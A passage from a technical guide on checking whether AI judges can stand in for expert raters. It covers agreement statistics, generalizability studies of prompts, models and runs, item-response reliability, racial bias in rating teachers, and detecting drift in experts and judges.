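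The new tolerance grows with human disagreement, which can make the test too lenient on hard tasks. A judge that answered at random started to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test below 0.2. By contrast, judges tend to fail the original test when the remaining experts are inconsistent, because it becomes hard to show that anyone is closer to them.

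### Comparing the judge with a second panel

A judge that beats a left-out expert may still be worse than a panel, because the average of three experts is much more accurate than any one of them. Showing that the judge can replace a panel requires comparing it with another panel. In the invented project, two separate panels of three correlate at 0.79. The judge correlates with a panel at 0.70, so it is clearly worse than three experts, though about as good as one.

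Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, used a design close to this one at a public hospital in South Africa. Panels of two specialists worked out reference diagnoses for 300 patients and scored one AI model's diagnosis of each patient from 1 to 5. A jury of three AI models then scored the same diagnoses, and the researchers averaged their scores. For comparison, a second human panel rescored 30 of the diagnoses. The table gives weighted kappas for agreement with the original panels.

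| | Diagnosis | List of possible diagnoses | Clinical reasoning | Patient safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI jury, 300 diagnoses | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Second human panel, 30 diagnoses | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

Bassett and colleagues conclude that the jury agrees better with the original panels than the second panel does. They use the right reference, but a kappa from 30 cases has a margin of roughly ±0.3, so differences of 0.01 to 0.09 are far too small to support that conclusion. Calculating the jury's kappa on the same 30 cases would at least remove the effect of chance in which cases the second panel received.

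The second panel also scored without the patients' records, as the jury did, while the original panels had seen everything. This makes the comparison between the jury and the second panel fair, but agreement between two fully informed panels might be much higher than 0.41. The jury was about one point stricter than the original panels on average, so the researchers had to recalibrate its scores. The results support using a recalibrated jury for its intended purpose, comparing ten AI models across thousands of scores, but they don't show that it could replace a panel that has the full records.

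### Matching the claim to the statistic

The table shows results for the invented project's judge, which correlates at 0.70 with the average of three experts and scores 0.2 points too low. Its typical error is 0.48 points (the square root of 0.23), compared with 0.41 for the average of three experts.

| Claim | Statistic that could support it | Result in the invented project | Tempting but insufficient |
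|---|---|---|---|
| "As good as one expert" | The judge and each left-out expert against the same remaining experts, with an interval for the difference | 0.67 against 0.63, too close to call with 200 answers | The judge's agreement with the average against the agreement between two experts |
| "Ranks answers by their true scores" | Correlation corrected for the experts' unreliability alone, with an interval | 0.79, so a fair ranking with many mistakes | A correlation also corrected for the judge's inconsistency |
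| "Close to the true score" | PRMSE and the typical error in points | 0.54 and 0.48 points, so no | Any correlation, since it ignores severity |
| "Safe to replace the panel" | The judge and a second, equally informed panel against the same reference, plus a check for biases that agreement misses | 0.70 against 0.79, so no | Passing a test against single experts |

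## Measure the judge's own inconsistency

So far, the judge in the invented project has been one model with one prompt, scoring each answer once. With a different prompt, another model or a second run, some scores would have changed. Prompt, model and run are therefore facets of the judge, just as expert and occasion are facets of the human ratings. A G-study can measure how much each one affects the scores. The study needs no expert labels, so the team can use as many answers as it likes.

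### A G-study of prompts, models and runs

The tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* works through such a study with data simulated from chosen variances, so its figures illustrate the method and don't describe any real model. In the simulation, 120 learners of English each write to a professor to ask for an extension. Three models score every request from 0 to 5, using four wordings of the same prompt and five runs of each combination, for a total of 7,200 scores. The wordings differ in the order of the score descriptions, the role they give the model and the output format. A wording that added a criterion would count as a different judge, because it would change what the scores measure.

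| Component | Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Real differences between responses, as the judges see them | 1.089 | 67.5% |
| Prompt | Some wordings produce lower scores | 0.053 | 3.3% |
| Model | Some models are stricter | 0.077 | 4.8% |
| Response by prompt | Wordings rank responses differently | 0.052 | 3.2% |
| Response by model | Models rank responses differently | 0.154 | 9.5% |
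| Prompt by model | A wording makes some models stricter than others | 0.009 | 0.5% |
| Response by prompt by model | A combination favors particular responses | 0.072 | 4.5% |
| Run | The same judge scores differently next time, plus anything unexplained | 0.108 | 6.7% |

The first component replaces true-score variance, but the "true score" is now the average over all acceptable prompts, models and runs, and does not include the experts' ratings.

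Many researchers check a judge by running it several times and comparing the results. In the tutorial, the median agreement between runs of the same prompt and model was 0.93. A model's lasting opinion of a response is the same in every run, and so is the effect of the wording, so both count as agreement:

$$\frac{1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072}{1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108} = 0.93$$

If the researcher would have accepted another prompt and another model, only the 1.089 belongs in the numerator, and the generalizability coefficient for a single score is 1.089 / 1.475 = 0.74. This is another case of Brennan's "problem of one", with the judge as the constant condition.

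To predict the reliability of an average over $n_q$ prompts, $n_m$ models and $n_r$ runs, the tutorial divides each source of error by the number of conditions that average it out:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{ranking}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{iq}}{n_q} + \frac{\sigma^2_{im}}{n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{iqm}}{n_q n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{n_q n_m n_r}$$

The table compares several designs. Its last column uses the same components but treats the models as fixed.

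| Prompts × models × runs | Calls per response | Ranking | Level | Ranking, models fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 1 × 3 × 1 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Running one judge five times raises the coefficient only from 0.74 to 0.78, because repeated runs reduce only the last term. Even unlimited runs would not raise it above 0.80. Using two prompts with each of two models takes four calls instead of five and raises the coefficient to 0.88.

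### Treating the models as fixed

If the team will use only these models, it can treat them as fixed, so that a model's consistent tendency to score a particular response high or low no longer counts as error. With four prompts and three models, this raises the coefficient from 0.93 to 0.98.

It also changes the best way to use four calls. If other models would be equally acceptable, running two prompts on each of two models is best. If the team has settled on one model, running four wordings of the prompt on that model is better (0.96 against 0.94), because there is no reason to average over models.

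If the model consistently overrates confident answers, an analysis that treats the model as fixed counts that preference as signal, even though it is an error when the target is the experts' true score. The 0.96 would then mean only that the average closely reflects how this model tends to score.

The same problem arises when all the models share a preference. The tutorial's simulated models were built to reward long responses more than the human raters did. This preference was counted in the first component, which was 1.089 for the models and 0.871 for the humans, so it made the models look more reliable.

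For its own G-study, the team can extend the mixed model it used for the experts:

```
lmer(score ~ 1 + (1 | item) + (1 | prompt) + (1 | model)
     + (1 | item:prompt) + (1 | item:model) + (1 | prompt:model)
     + (1 | item:prompt:model), data = judge_scores)
```

The team needs to run at least some combinations twice to separate the last interaction from run-to-run variation. It also needs enough prompt wordings. With only three models and four prompts, the tutorial's 95% interval for differences in severity ran from 0.02 to 4.1 for models and from 0.02 to 1.0 for prompts. Extra wordings are easy to add, so the tutorial recommends using six to ten and having two experts confirm beforehand that they all mean the same thing.

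### Variation in real judges

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) measures run-to-run variation on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers to difficult user requests. Rerunning the judge under identical conditions changed the outcome for 21.2% of the requests, but most of the changes canceled out, so the overall score moved by only about one point. A team that acts on individual verdicts should therefore take this variation seriously, though it may hardly matter to a team that reports an average.

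When the judge was told to give only a label, the share of changed outcomes was 28.2 percentage points higher than between identical runs, and the overall score fell by 4.09 points. Telling the judge to put accuracy first changed a further 6.7% of outcomes but barely moved the overall score. Without the identical reruns, all of these effects would have looked larger than they were.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict. Two single runs would disagree more often than that, roughly a fifth of the time, since either one could be the exception. The average also hides a wide spread. About half the pairs were nearly always decided the same way, but one had no verdict that reached even half of the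 runs. (Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so some of the variation may come from the order.)

Setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose its most likely output, reduced the average to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. But it wouldn't remove the effects of prompt wording or model choice. On ten of the pairs, Yagubyan tried a second prompt with the same meaning, and the most common verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. The two judges agreed on only 22 of the 29 pairs.

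These were old, small models and a few deliberately close pairs. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) covers more: 12 judges, up to Claude Opus 4.6, and 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. Eleven of the judges scored every essay at least three times, and the twelfth scored only the Portuguese ones. One or two runs were enough for a dependability coefficient of at least 0.80 across repeated scores from the same judge. But even when more runs were averaged, a second trained rater was still more accurate than the judges on three of the four English essay sets.

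The judges differed mainly in severity. On the Portuguese essays, scored from 0 to 1,000, the strictest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart, and differences in severity accounted for 16.7% of the variance, compared with only 4.8% in the tutorial's simulation. The judges' correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, so a team that looked only at correlations would have thought the judges almost interchangeable. Rewording the rubric changed the judges' order of severity only slightly in Portuguese (Kendall's tau of 0.89) but considerably in English (0.56).

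In the invented project, averaging a great many runs would raise the judge's correlation with the true scores only from 0.79 to 0.83, so the team would probably gain more by testing other prompts and models.

### Why a reliability coefficient can describe the items

A team with only one judge and one prompt might try to calculate reliability from the judge's verdicts alone. Zhu explains why this doesn't work. When a judge checks each answer against $K$ yes/no points, the usual coefficient is KR-20:

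$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

$p_j$ is the share of answers that satisfy point $j$, and $s^2$ is the variance of the total scores. The coefficient is high when answers that satisfy one point tend to satisfy the others.

Zhu built answers to science questions so that each of ten points appeared in about 55% of the answers. The correct totals had a variance of 4.67, and the variances of the ten points sum to 2.48, so Cronbach's alpha is 10/9 × (1 − 2.48 / 4.67) = 0.52. These labels contain no errors, so the modest figure comes entirely from how Zhu built the answers.

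The judge's verdicts gave the same KR-20 of 0.52, partly by coincidence, although 4.7% of them were wrong. The same number of errors scattered independently would have lowered it to about 0.47. But 46 of the judge's 85 errors were in just three of the 13 questions, and nearly all the errors credited an answer with a point it didn't make. When a judge repeatedly does this for the same answer, its verdicts on that answer become more alike, which can raise KR-20.

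In Zhu's simulations, changing only the spread of the answers moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. A judge that was wrong 20% of the time scored slightly higher than one that was wrong 10% of the time (0.457 against 0.451) because its answers were more varied.

Livingston–Lewis accuracy, which estimates from the scores alone how often pass and fail decisions are correct, has a similar weakness. It treats the ten checklist points as a sample from a larger set and counts chance variation in which points were chosen as error. At a pass mark of five points, it estimated 81% accuracy for the judge and 78% for the error-free labels, while the judge's decisions were correct 93% of the time.

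A team can learn about the judge itself only by comparing it with correct labels or varying its prompt. Zhu recommends that teams with correct labels also calculate every coefficient on those labels, to see what an error-free judge would get. A coefficient of 0.52 doesn't count against the judge if an error-free judge would also get 0.52.

Zhu proposes that teams without correct labels score every answer under several wordings of the prompt. This can reveal inconsistency that repeated runs would miss, even in a judge that always gives identical scores for the same prompt. Zhu simulated such a judge with 210 answers and three wordings. Its dependability averaged 0.87, but the middle 90% of the simulated studies ranged from 0.67 to 0.99, so three wordings are too few for a precise estimate.

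### Choi's item-response method

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, also vary the prompt, but they use a threshold model like the one for experts, with prompts in the experts' place. An item's hidden quality $\eta_i$ is the same under every prompt. Besides its own cut-offs $\tau_{qk}$, each prompt $q$ has its own sharpness $\alpha_q$, which is high if small differences in quality reliably change the score:

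$$P(X_{iq} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_q(\eta_i - \tau_{qk})}}$$

They compare the original prompt with three slightly altered versions, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. They then calculate two figures from the fitted model.

The first is prompt consistency. For each prompt, Choi and colleagues group the items that received the same score, calculate how much the estimated quality varies within each group, and average the results. They then divide the standard deviation of the four prompts' averages by their mean. If the averages are 0.18, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.22, the result is 0.016 / 0.20 = 0.08. They accept values up to 0.10.

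The second, marginal reliability, is the variance of the estimated qualities divided by the sum of that variance and the average uncertainty of the estimates. They require it to be at least 0.70.

Choi and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, on summaries, chat replies, general answers and AI-generated images. No model met both thresholds on every criterion. Larger models were usually less sensitive to the prompt when judging text, but not when judging images.

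More detailed instructions often improved prompt consistency. When GPT-4o rated how natural chat replies sounded, detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning reduced its inconsistency from 0.28 to 0.01. But adding step-by-step reasoning to the detailed instructions made GPT-4o-mini less consistent on all five chat criteria. Changing the scale had more effect on marginal reliability. For naturalness, marginal reliability ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 across the models on a three-point scale and from 0.91 to 0.95 on a five-point scale. A seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain.

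Prompt consistency has two weaknesses as a pass/fail test. It uses only four prompts, so a result of 0.10 is roughly compatible with a long-run value anywhere from 0.06 to 0.37. It also doesn't measure severity. If a new wording made the judge exactly one point stricter on every item, the groups would stay the same and the wording would appear to have no effect.

A judge can have high marginal reliability without measuring the right thing. On images, all seven models had reliabilities between 0.80 and 0.96, but their scores had correlations near zero with human ratings. The hidden quality is whatever one judge's scores have in common across the four prompts, so it includes any error the judge makes under all four.

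Choi and colleagues say that a judge with low marginal reliability "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Zhu objects that the figure depends on how much the items differ. Suppose the estimated qualities have a variance of 0.8 and an average uncertainty of 0.2, which gives a reliability of 0.80. If the same judge scored items with half that variance and the same uncertainty, its reliability would be 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67, and it would fail. The results support the objection. All seven models had reliabilities between 0.34 and 0.53 when judging whether a chat reply was understandable. It seems more likely that the scale was yes/no, or that nearly all the replies were understandable, than that all seven judges were incapable.

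### Rating teachers from lesson transcripts

*All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) applied several of these methods to a task on which even trained experts agree poorly. The data come from fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics lessons in about 50 US schools, the same collection that Hardy and Kim later used. Sixty-three raters with a background in mathematics scored videos of the lessons on 13 criteria from the Mathematical Quality of Instruction, the rubric in Hill and colleagues' study. The raters had passed a certification test and met every two weeks to keep their scoring consistent. At least two raters scored each lesson.

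Hardy compared them with two kinds of AI rater, both of which read transcripts. The first was ChatGPT, whose ratings came from a 2023 study by Wang and Demszky. They tried three prompts: one with a short description of the criterion, one with a description of each score, and one that asked for reasoning first. These ratings covered only four of the criteria. The second kind was a set of five encoders, small models that turn text into scores instead of writing replies. Hardy trained them on the human ratings of other lessons, using text-processing models published between 2021 and 2023. All of these models, including ChatGPT, are now old.

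The encoders looked better than the experts by the usual check. The table shows the rank correlation of each kind of rater with a randomly chosen human rater of the same lesson.

| Criterion | Another human | Encoders | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's explanations | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Imprecise mathematical language | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Dealing with students' errors | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
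| Students' questions and reasoning | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.12 |

The encoders were also ahead on the other nine criteria. This is possible because they learned from many raters, so their scores contained less of any one person's noise. If two humans correlate at 0.27, a perfect judge could correlate with one of them at about √0.27 = 0.52, so a correlation of 0.46 is plausible.

### Generalizability and corrected correlations

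Hardy then measured how well a rating reflects the teacher rather than the particular lesson or rater. Across all the criteria each group had rated, the encoders no longer led, with a generalizability coefficient of 0.106, compared with 0.114 for the experts and 0.007 for the GPT models.

The experts' figure is low partly because it measures how reliably their ratings rank teachers rather than individual lessons. In the experts' ratings of explanations, 11.7% of the variance was between teachers, 21.3% was between lessons by the same teacher, and 22.0% came from rater severity. The coefficient for ranking teachers is 11.7 / 78.0 = 0.15, but for ranking individual lessons it would be (11.7 + 21.3) / 78.0 = 0.42. A project that scores single answers should use 0.42 for comparison.

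The encoders' average also hides large differences between criteria. The encoders had a higher coefficient than the experts on eight of the 13 criteria, but 0.00 on teachers' explanations, where they had agreed so well with human raters. Hardy suggests that they had picked up speech patterns that go with high ratings but aren't part of the teacher's explanations. The transcripts didn't mark who was speaking, so the encoders couldn't easily tell a teacher's explanation from a student's.

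Hardy tested whether the models and the experts were responding to the same qualities in a teacher by correlating a human rating of one lesson with a model's rating of a different lesson by the same teacher. Using different lessons prevents the peculiarities of one lesson from raising the correlation. Hardy then divided the correlation by the square root of the product of the two generalizability coefficients, as in Spearman's correction for noise in both measures.

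Two human raters had a corrected correlation of 1.0 on all four criteria. This is almost guaranteed, because the correlation between two experts who rate different lessons is nearly the same as the experts' generalizability coefficient. The result doesn't show that the experts were right. The encoders' corrected correlations with humans were also mostly close to 1.0, with explanations the clear exception. The GPT models' corrected correlations were low, and Hardy concludes that their ratings were unrelated to the experts'.

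When reliabilities are this low, a small change in the observed correlation produces a large change in the corrected one. If the coefficients are 0.13 and 0.10, the divisor is 0.114, so an observed correlation of 0.05 becomes 0.44 and one of 0.10 becomes 0.88. When a coefficient is zero, as it was for the GPT models on two of the four criteria, the correction can't be calculated. For those criteria, the better evidence against the GPT models is that their ratings barely distinguished one teacher from another.

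### Differences by teachers' race

Hardy also used a hierarchical rater model to estimate how severely each rater scored Black and White teachers. The model estimates a true rating for each lesson from all the raters' scores, then estimates how far each rater tends to depart from it. On average, the GPT models were harsher toward Black teachers than toward White teachers by 0.62 on a standardized scale. They did worse than the human raters on three of the four criteria, and the result on the fourth was unclear.

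The encoders were at least as fair as the humans on all four. But on another criterion, developing generalizations, every encoder was harsher toward Black teachers. Fewer than 1% of the training ratings for that criterion had the top score, so the encoders had very few good examples to learn from. One human rater was also much harsher toward Black teachers, especially on a criterion that requires working out what the teacher was trying to say. Hardy suspects the GPT models were less familiar with African-American English, but the study didn't test this. If nearly all the raters shared a bias, this method would miss it, because the estimated true ratings would contain the bias too.

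### Adding a model to human observers

A school might use a model alongside its human observers. Hardy used a D-study to predict the result if a person watched 15 minutes of a lesson and a model read the transcript of the whole lesson. With three encoders, one administrator who observed two lessons could improve the ratings as much as two administrators who each observed five, which would reduce the number of visits from ten to two. Adding the GPT models would make the ratings less reliable than the human ratings alone, because these models would add noise and almost no information about the teacher.

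The encoders clearly helped on only two of the four criteria, imprecise language and dealing with students' errors. The projection also counts whatever is consistent in an encoder's ratings of a teacher as true score, so a consistent mistake would look like an improvement. Nobody has tested the combination in schools, and Hardy advises against using the encoders there in their current form.

Newer models haven't solved this task. The 16 leading models that Hardy and Kim tested in 2026 still agreed more with one another than with the experts. The models' ratings of different aspects of teaching also rose and fell together more than the experts' did, so the models may have been scoring a general impression of good teaching.

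Hardy and Kim applied a G-study to the models' errors instead of their scores. They put each rating and the teacher's value-added measure on a common scale, squared the difference, and split the variation in these squared errors by lesson, criterion, model and prompt. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the variation. Noise in the value-added measure makes that share look smaller, so a better model might help somewhat more than the figure suggests. The team in the invented project could run the same analysis with its experts' average in place of the value-added measure. This would show how much the choice of prompt affects the judge's accuracy, whereas a G-study of the judge's scores would show only how much a new prompt changes them.

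## Detect drift in the experts and in the judge

A calibration set shows how the experts and the judge scored at one time. Drift is a change over time in how an expert or a judge scores the same material. If the judge in the invented project grades answers for a year, both it and the experts who check it may drift.

### Forms of drift

| Form | Example | Sign when experts re-score old answers |
|---|---|---|
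| Changing severity | An expert now gives a 4 to answers that used to get a 3 | The average moves |
| Narrowing use of the scale | An expert stops giving 1s and 5s | The scores spread less than before |
| Falling consistency | A tired expert reads less carefully | New scores match old ones less closely |
| Changing criteria | An expert starts to mark down long answers | Scores move for one kind of answer, and the written reasons change |

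*Rater effects* (Eckes, 2017) reports that researchers generally consider severity the most widespread and harmful rater effect. But a team that watches only average scores will miss rater effects that leave the average unchanged. For example, if an expert moves every score halfway toward the average of 3.2, the average stays the same, but an answer that used to get 4.2 now gets 3.7 and misses a pass mark of 4.

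*Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process* (Quellmalz, 1980) distinguishes gradual change within a scoring session from differences between sessions. Shuffling the answers stops gradual change from favoring one group of them. To detect differences between sessions, the team needs experts to score some of the same answers in each session.

### Drift in human scoring

Drift can be small in a large testing program. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports fairly stable mathematics scoring, slightly harsher scoring of short English answers, and essay scoring that became harsher or more lenient depending on the trait. Together these changes moved students' results by less than one point, on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points. However, a test result combines many items, so shifts in opposite directions can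 cancel in a way they can't for a single answer's score.

Individual raters are less steady. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed raters of the writing paper in a national English exam from 2002 to 2014. Their severity and consistency changed enough that one year's figures predicted the next year's poorly. A panel of three experts is therefore at more risk of drift than a large pool.

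Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University each rate one research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. Each researcher got a different idea, taken from a recent paper in their field, and didn't know they would see it again. The ratings rose by an average of 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 1.01, so the researchers may have been no more lenient the second time.

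Low consistency was the clearer result. The intraclass correlation between the two ratings was 0.59, whereas the experts in the invented project would reach 0.85 on the same basis. A single researcher's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points before we could confidently call it a real change of mind. It would take at least three rounds to show whether consistency was falling, and this study had only two.

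### Criteria that change as experts see more outputs

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine software practitioners build automatic checks for an AI system that extracted names from tweets. Grading the outputs changed the criteria the participants were grading by, which the researchers call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most were. One gave some outputs a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

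Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't fully settle their criteria before they judge outputs. Their study is weak evidence for such a general claim. It had nine participants in sessions of about an hour, and they were inventing their criteria as they went.

Later studies found similar changes. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) had five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten lay users and five AI models write criteria before and after reading three AI answers per task. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand until they had read some answers, and then wrote an average of 4.2 each. Some new criteria responded to real problems, as when one dietitian ruled out the paleo diet after an answer recommended it. But all the groups also began to ask for features that the answers they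 read happened to have, so Szymanski and colleagues wonder whether this was learning or overfitting. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered its criteria without seeing answers, so extra time to think may explain part of the change.

People's criteria can change in different directions. In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024), some people building a judge made their criteria more specific and others made them broader. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), the evaluators assessed AI answers over three rounds and merged many criteria into a few overall impressions.

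By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in how much weight researchers gave to eight fixed criteria. Criteria drift is probably strongest while people are still writing the rubric. The team should therefore have its experts score a pilot batch with answers from every system, revise the rubric, and rescore the batch. If a new system makes a new kind of error, the rubric may need another revision.

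### A false improvement

In the invented project, suppose three experts score 100 answers from the old system and then 100 from the new one. The two sets are equally good, with a true average of 3.2. Between the two sets, all three experts become 0.3 points more lenient. The judge still scores 0.2 points too low.

| | First half, old system | Second half, new system | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
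| True average | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Experts' average | 3.2 | 3.5 | +0.3 |
| Judge's average | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Judge minus experts | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 |

The new system seems to be better and the judge seems to have become harsher, though neither has changed. The standard error of the difference between the experts' two averages is √(2 × 0.633 / 100) = 0.11, so the false improvement would easily pass a significance test. Scoring more answers would only make the improvement look more certain. The judge's steady average is some evidence that the experts have drifted, but the figures would be the same if the system had really improved and the judge's scores didn't reflect it.

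Zhang and colleagues had this problem. They used the first round of ratings to tune an AI evaluator, which then chose new AI-generated ideas for the second round. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher, but ratings of the unchanged idea had also risen, by 0.44. After the researchers subtracted each person's own change, the difference was −0.16, and they concluded that drift accounted for the apparent improvement.

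The corrected interval runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so it doesn't rule out a real gain of 0.29 either. With only one repeated idea per person, the correction added a lot of noise. On average, 2.8 of the six AI ideas also appeared in both rounds and could have served as extra anchors, although they weren't a random sample.

### Random order, anchors and re-scoring

The easiest protection against drift is to shuffle both systems' answers across the whole scoring period. The experts' extra leniency then raises both averages to 3.35, and the difference between them stays at zero. The drift only adds a little noise, which lowers the judge's correlation with the experts from 0.70 to 0.69.

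The team can't shuffle the two systems' answers together if the new system doesn't exist yet when the experts score the old one's answers. It then needs anchor items, which are previously scored answers that experts score again. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) describes how exam programs commonly mix expert-scored responses in with the rest. The team shouldn't label the anchors, because experts might take more care over them, and it should remove dates and system names.

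Testing programs also have current raters re-score a sample of old responses, a practice called trend scoring. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) describes several ways to draw the sample, such as taking equal numbers of responses at each score or matching the original mix of scores.

The choice of anchors matters because old scores contain errors. An expert may have given an answer a 2 partly because of a passing bad mood. If the same expert re-scores the answers they gave a 2, the new scores will average 3.2 − 0.83 × 1.2 = 2.2. If another equally strict expert re-scores them, the average will be 2.5. A team that re-scored only its old 2s would therefore wrongly conclude that its experts had become more lenient. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, warn that the usual statistics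 for re-scored papers assume the wrong sampling model. Drawing anchors at random is simplest; otherwise, the team can reweight them like any stratified sample.

For the same reason, an expert's old 5s will average less than 5 the second time, even if the expert uses the scale as before. To check for narrowing, the team should compare the standard deviation of all the new scores with that of all the old ones.

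The mixed model can estimate an occasion component if the team adds the scoring period:

```
lmer(score ~ period + (1 | item) + (1 | expert) + (1 | item:expert)
     + (1 | expert:period), data = ratings)
```

The coefficient for `period` is the shift the experts share, and the `expert:period` component measures how much the shift varied between experts. An anchor needs the same item label in both periods, or the model can't separate a change in the experts from a change in the answers.

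### How many anchors

To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about

$$n = \frac{7.85\, s_d^2}{\delta^2}$$

anchors, where $s_d^2$ is the variance of the difference between the new and old scores. When the same expert scores an answer twice, only momentary inconsistency counts, so $s_d^2$ is 2 × 0.15 = 0.30. For the average of the same three experts it is 0.10.

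| Shift to detect | One expert | Average of the same three experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 10 | 4 |
| 0.3 points | 27 | 9 |
| 0.2 points | 59 | 20 |
| 0.1 points | 236 | 79 |

The smallest numbers should be a little higher in practice, because the team also has to estimate the variance.

Experts should spread each round of anchor scoring over several days. If an expert scored all the anchors in one sitting each time, mood alone (a variance of 0.03 in the earlier example) would typically move the average by √(2 × 0.03) = 0.24 points between rounds, however many anchors there were. The original experts should also do the re-scoring. Two different panels of three would typically differ in severity by 0.26 points, so a new panel can show how far current scores are from the old ones, but not whether anyone drifted.

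For continuous scoring, the team can chart each expert's average difference from their own old scores every week. With ten anchors a week, the standard error of that average is 0.17. Limits at two standard errors would give about three false alarms with six experts over 12 weeks. Limits at three standard errors, or ±0.52, would avoid most false alarms but usually miss a shift of 0.3 in any one week. Averaging the last four weeks narrows these limits to ±0.26 and would catch a lasting shift of 0.3 about two times in three.

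### Retrain, adjust or re-score

Retraining makes sense when scoring is still going on and one expert has drifted from the others, or when the written reasons show that someone is misapplying the rubric. In *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, 46 experienced raters each scored up to 630 essays. The results suggest that the effect of first-day calibration lasted at least three scoring days, so daily retraining may be unnecessary, but they don't show that the effect lasts for weeks.

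If all scores have shifted by about the same amount, the team can subtract the average difference on the anchors. This helps on average only if the real shift is larger than the standard error of the estimate, which is about 0.1 for one expert with 27 anchors. (Models that estimate each expert's severity can make such adjustments for many experts at once.)

If the experts have narrowed their use of the scale, become inconsistent or changed their criteria, no single adjustment can correct their scores. The team has to re-score the affected answers, starting with those near the pass mark if money is short.

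The Center for Assessment notes that exam programs usually don't care whether an adjustment makes scoring better or worse, because they only want the two occasions to be comparable. The difference matters when calibrating a judge. If experts have become harsher because they now notice wrong doses they used to miss, their new scores are the better target, so the team should re-score the old answers instead of adjusting the new scores back.

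### Tests for a changed judge

A frozen set is a fixed collection of answers with stored scores from the experts and the judge. It can test only some changes to a judge.

| Change | Test |
|---|---|
| The provider updates the model | Run both versions on the frozen set and compare their scores answer by answer |
| The team edits the prompt | Compare both prompts with stored expert scores that the team didn't use while editing |
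| The judge receives new kinds of answers | Have experts score a random sample of the new answers |

The frozen set can't detect the judge's errors on new kinds of answers, because the judge would score the old answers as before even if it misjudged all the new ones.

### A preregistered audit of essay judges

Sunkavalli's audit of 12 essay judges shows how much a model update can matter. Sunkavalli preregistered the hypotheses and decision rules. The 110,571 model calls cost about $460. The table compares five pairs of older and newer models on the 977 Portuguese essays, which human graders had scored from 0 to 1,000. Severity is the judge's average minus the human average.

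| Older and newer model | Severity | Shift | Correlation with humans | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 | −101, −56 | +45 | 0.51, 0.51 | 0.32, 0.36 |
| Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 | −56, −189 | −133 | 0.51, 0.53 | 0.36, 0.25 |
| Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 | −127, −147 | −19 | 0.55, 0.56 | 0.36, 0.35 |
| Nova Lite, Nova 2 Lite | −148, −23 | +125 | 0.47, 0.50 | 0.18, 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Maverick | +30, −40 | −71 | 0.50, 0.53 | 0.38, 0.38 |

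(Rounding explains the small mismatches.) All five shifts were too large to be due to chance. A team that tracked only the correlation would have thought Sonnet 4.6 slightly better than Sonnet 4.5, although Sonnet 4.6 scored essays 133 points lower. On a five-point scale, that would be about half a point.

Sunkavalli predicted that severity would change while weighted kappa stayed the same. Instead, kappa clearly changed in four of the five pairs, though only by about 0.01 for Opus. It hardly changed for the Llama models, probably because the older one was too lenient by about as much as the newer one was too harsh. A change in kappa can therefore be a sign that severity has changed, but it doesn't show the direction, and sometimes severity changes while kappa barely moves.

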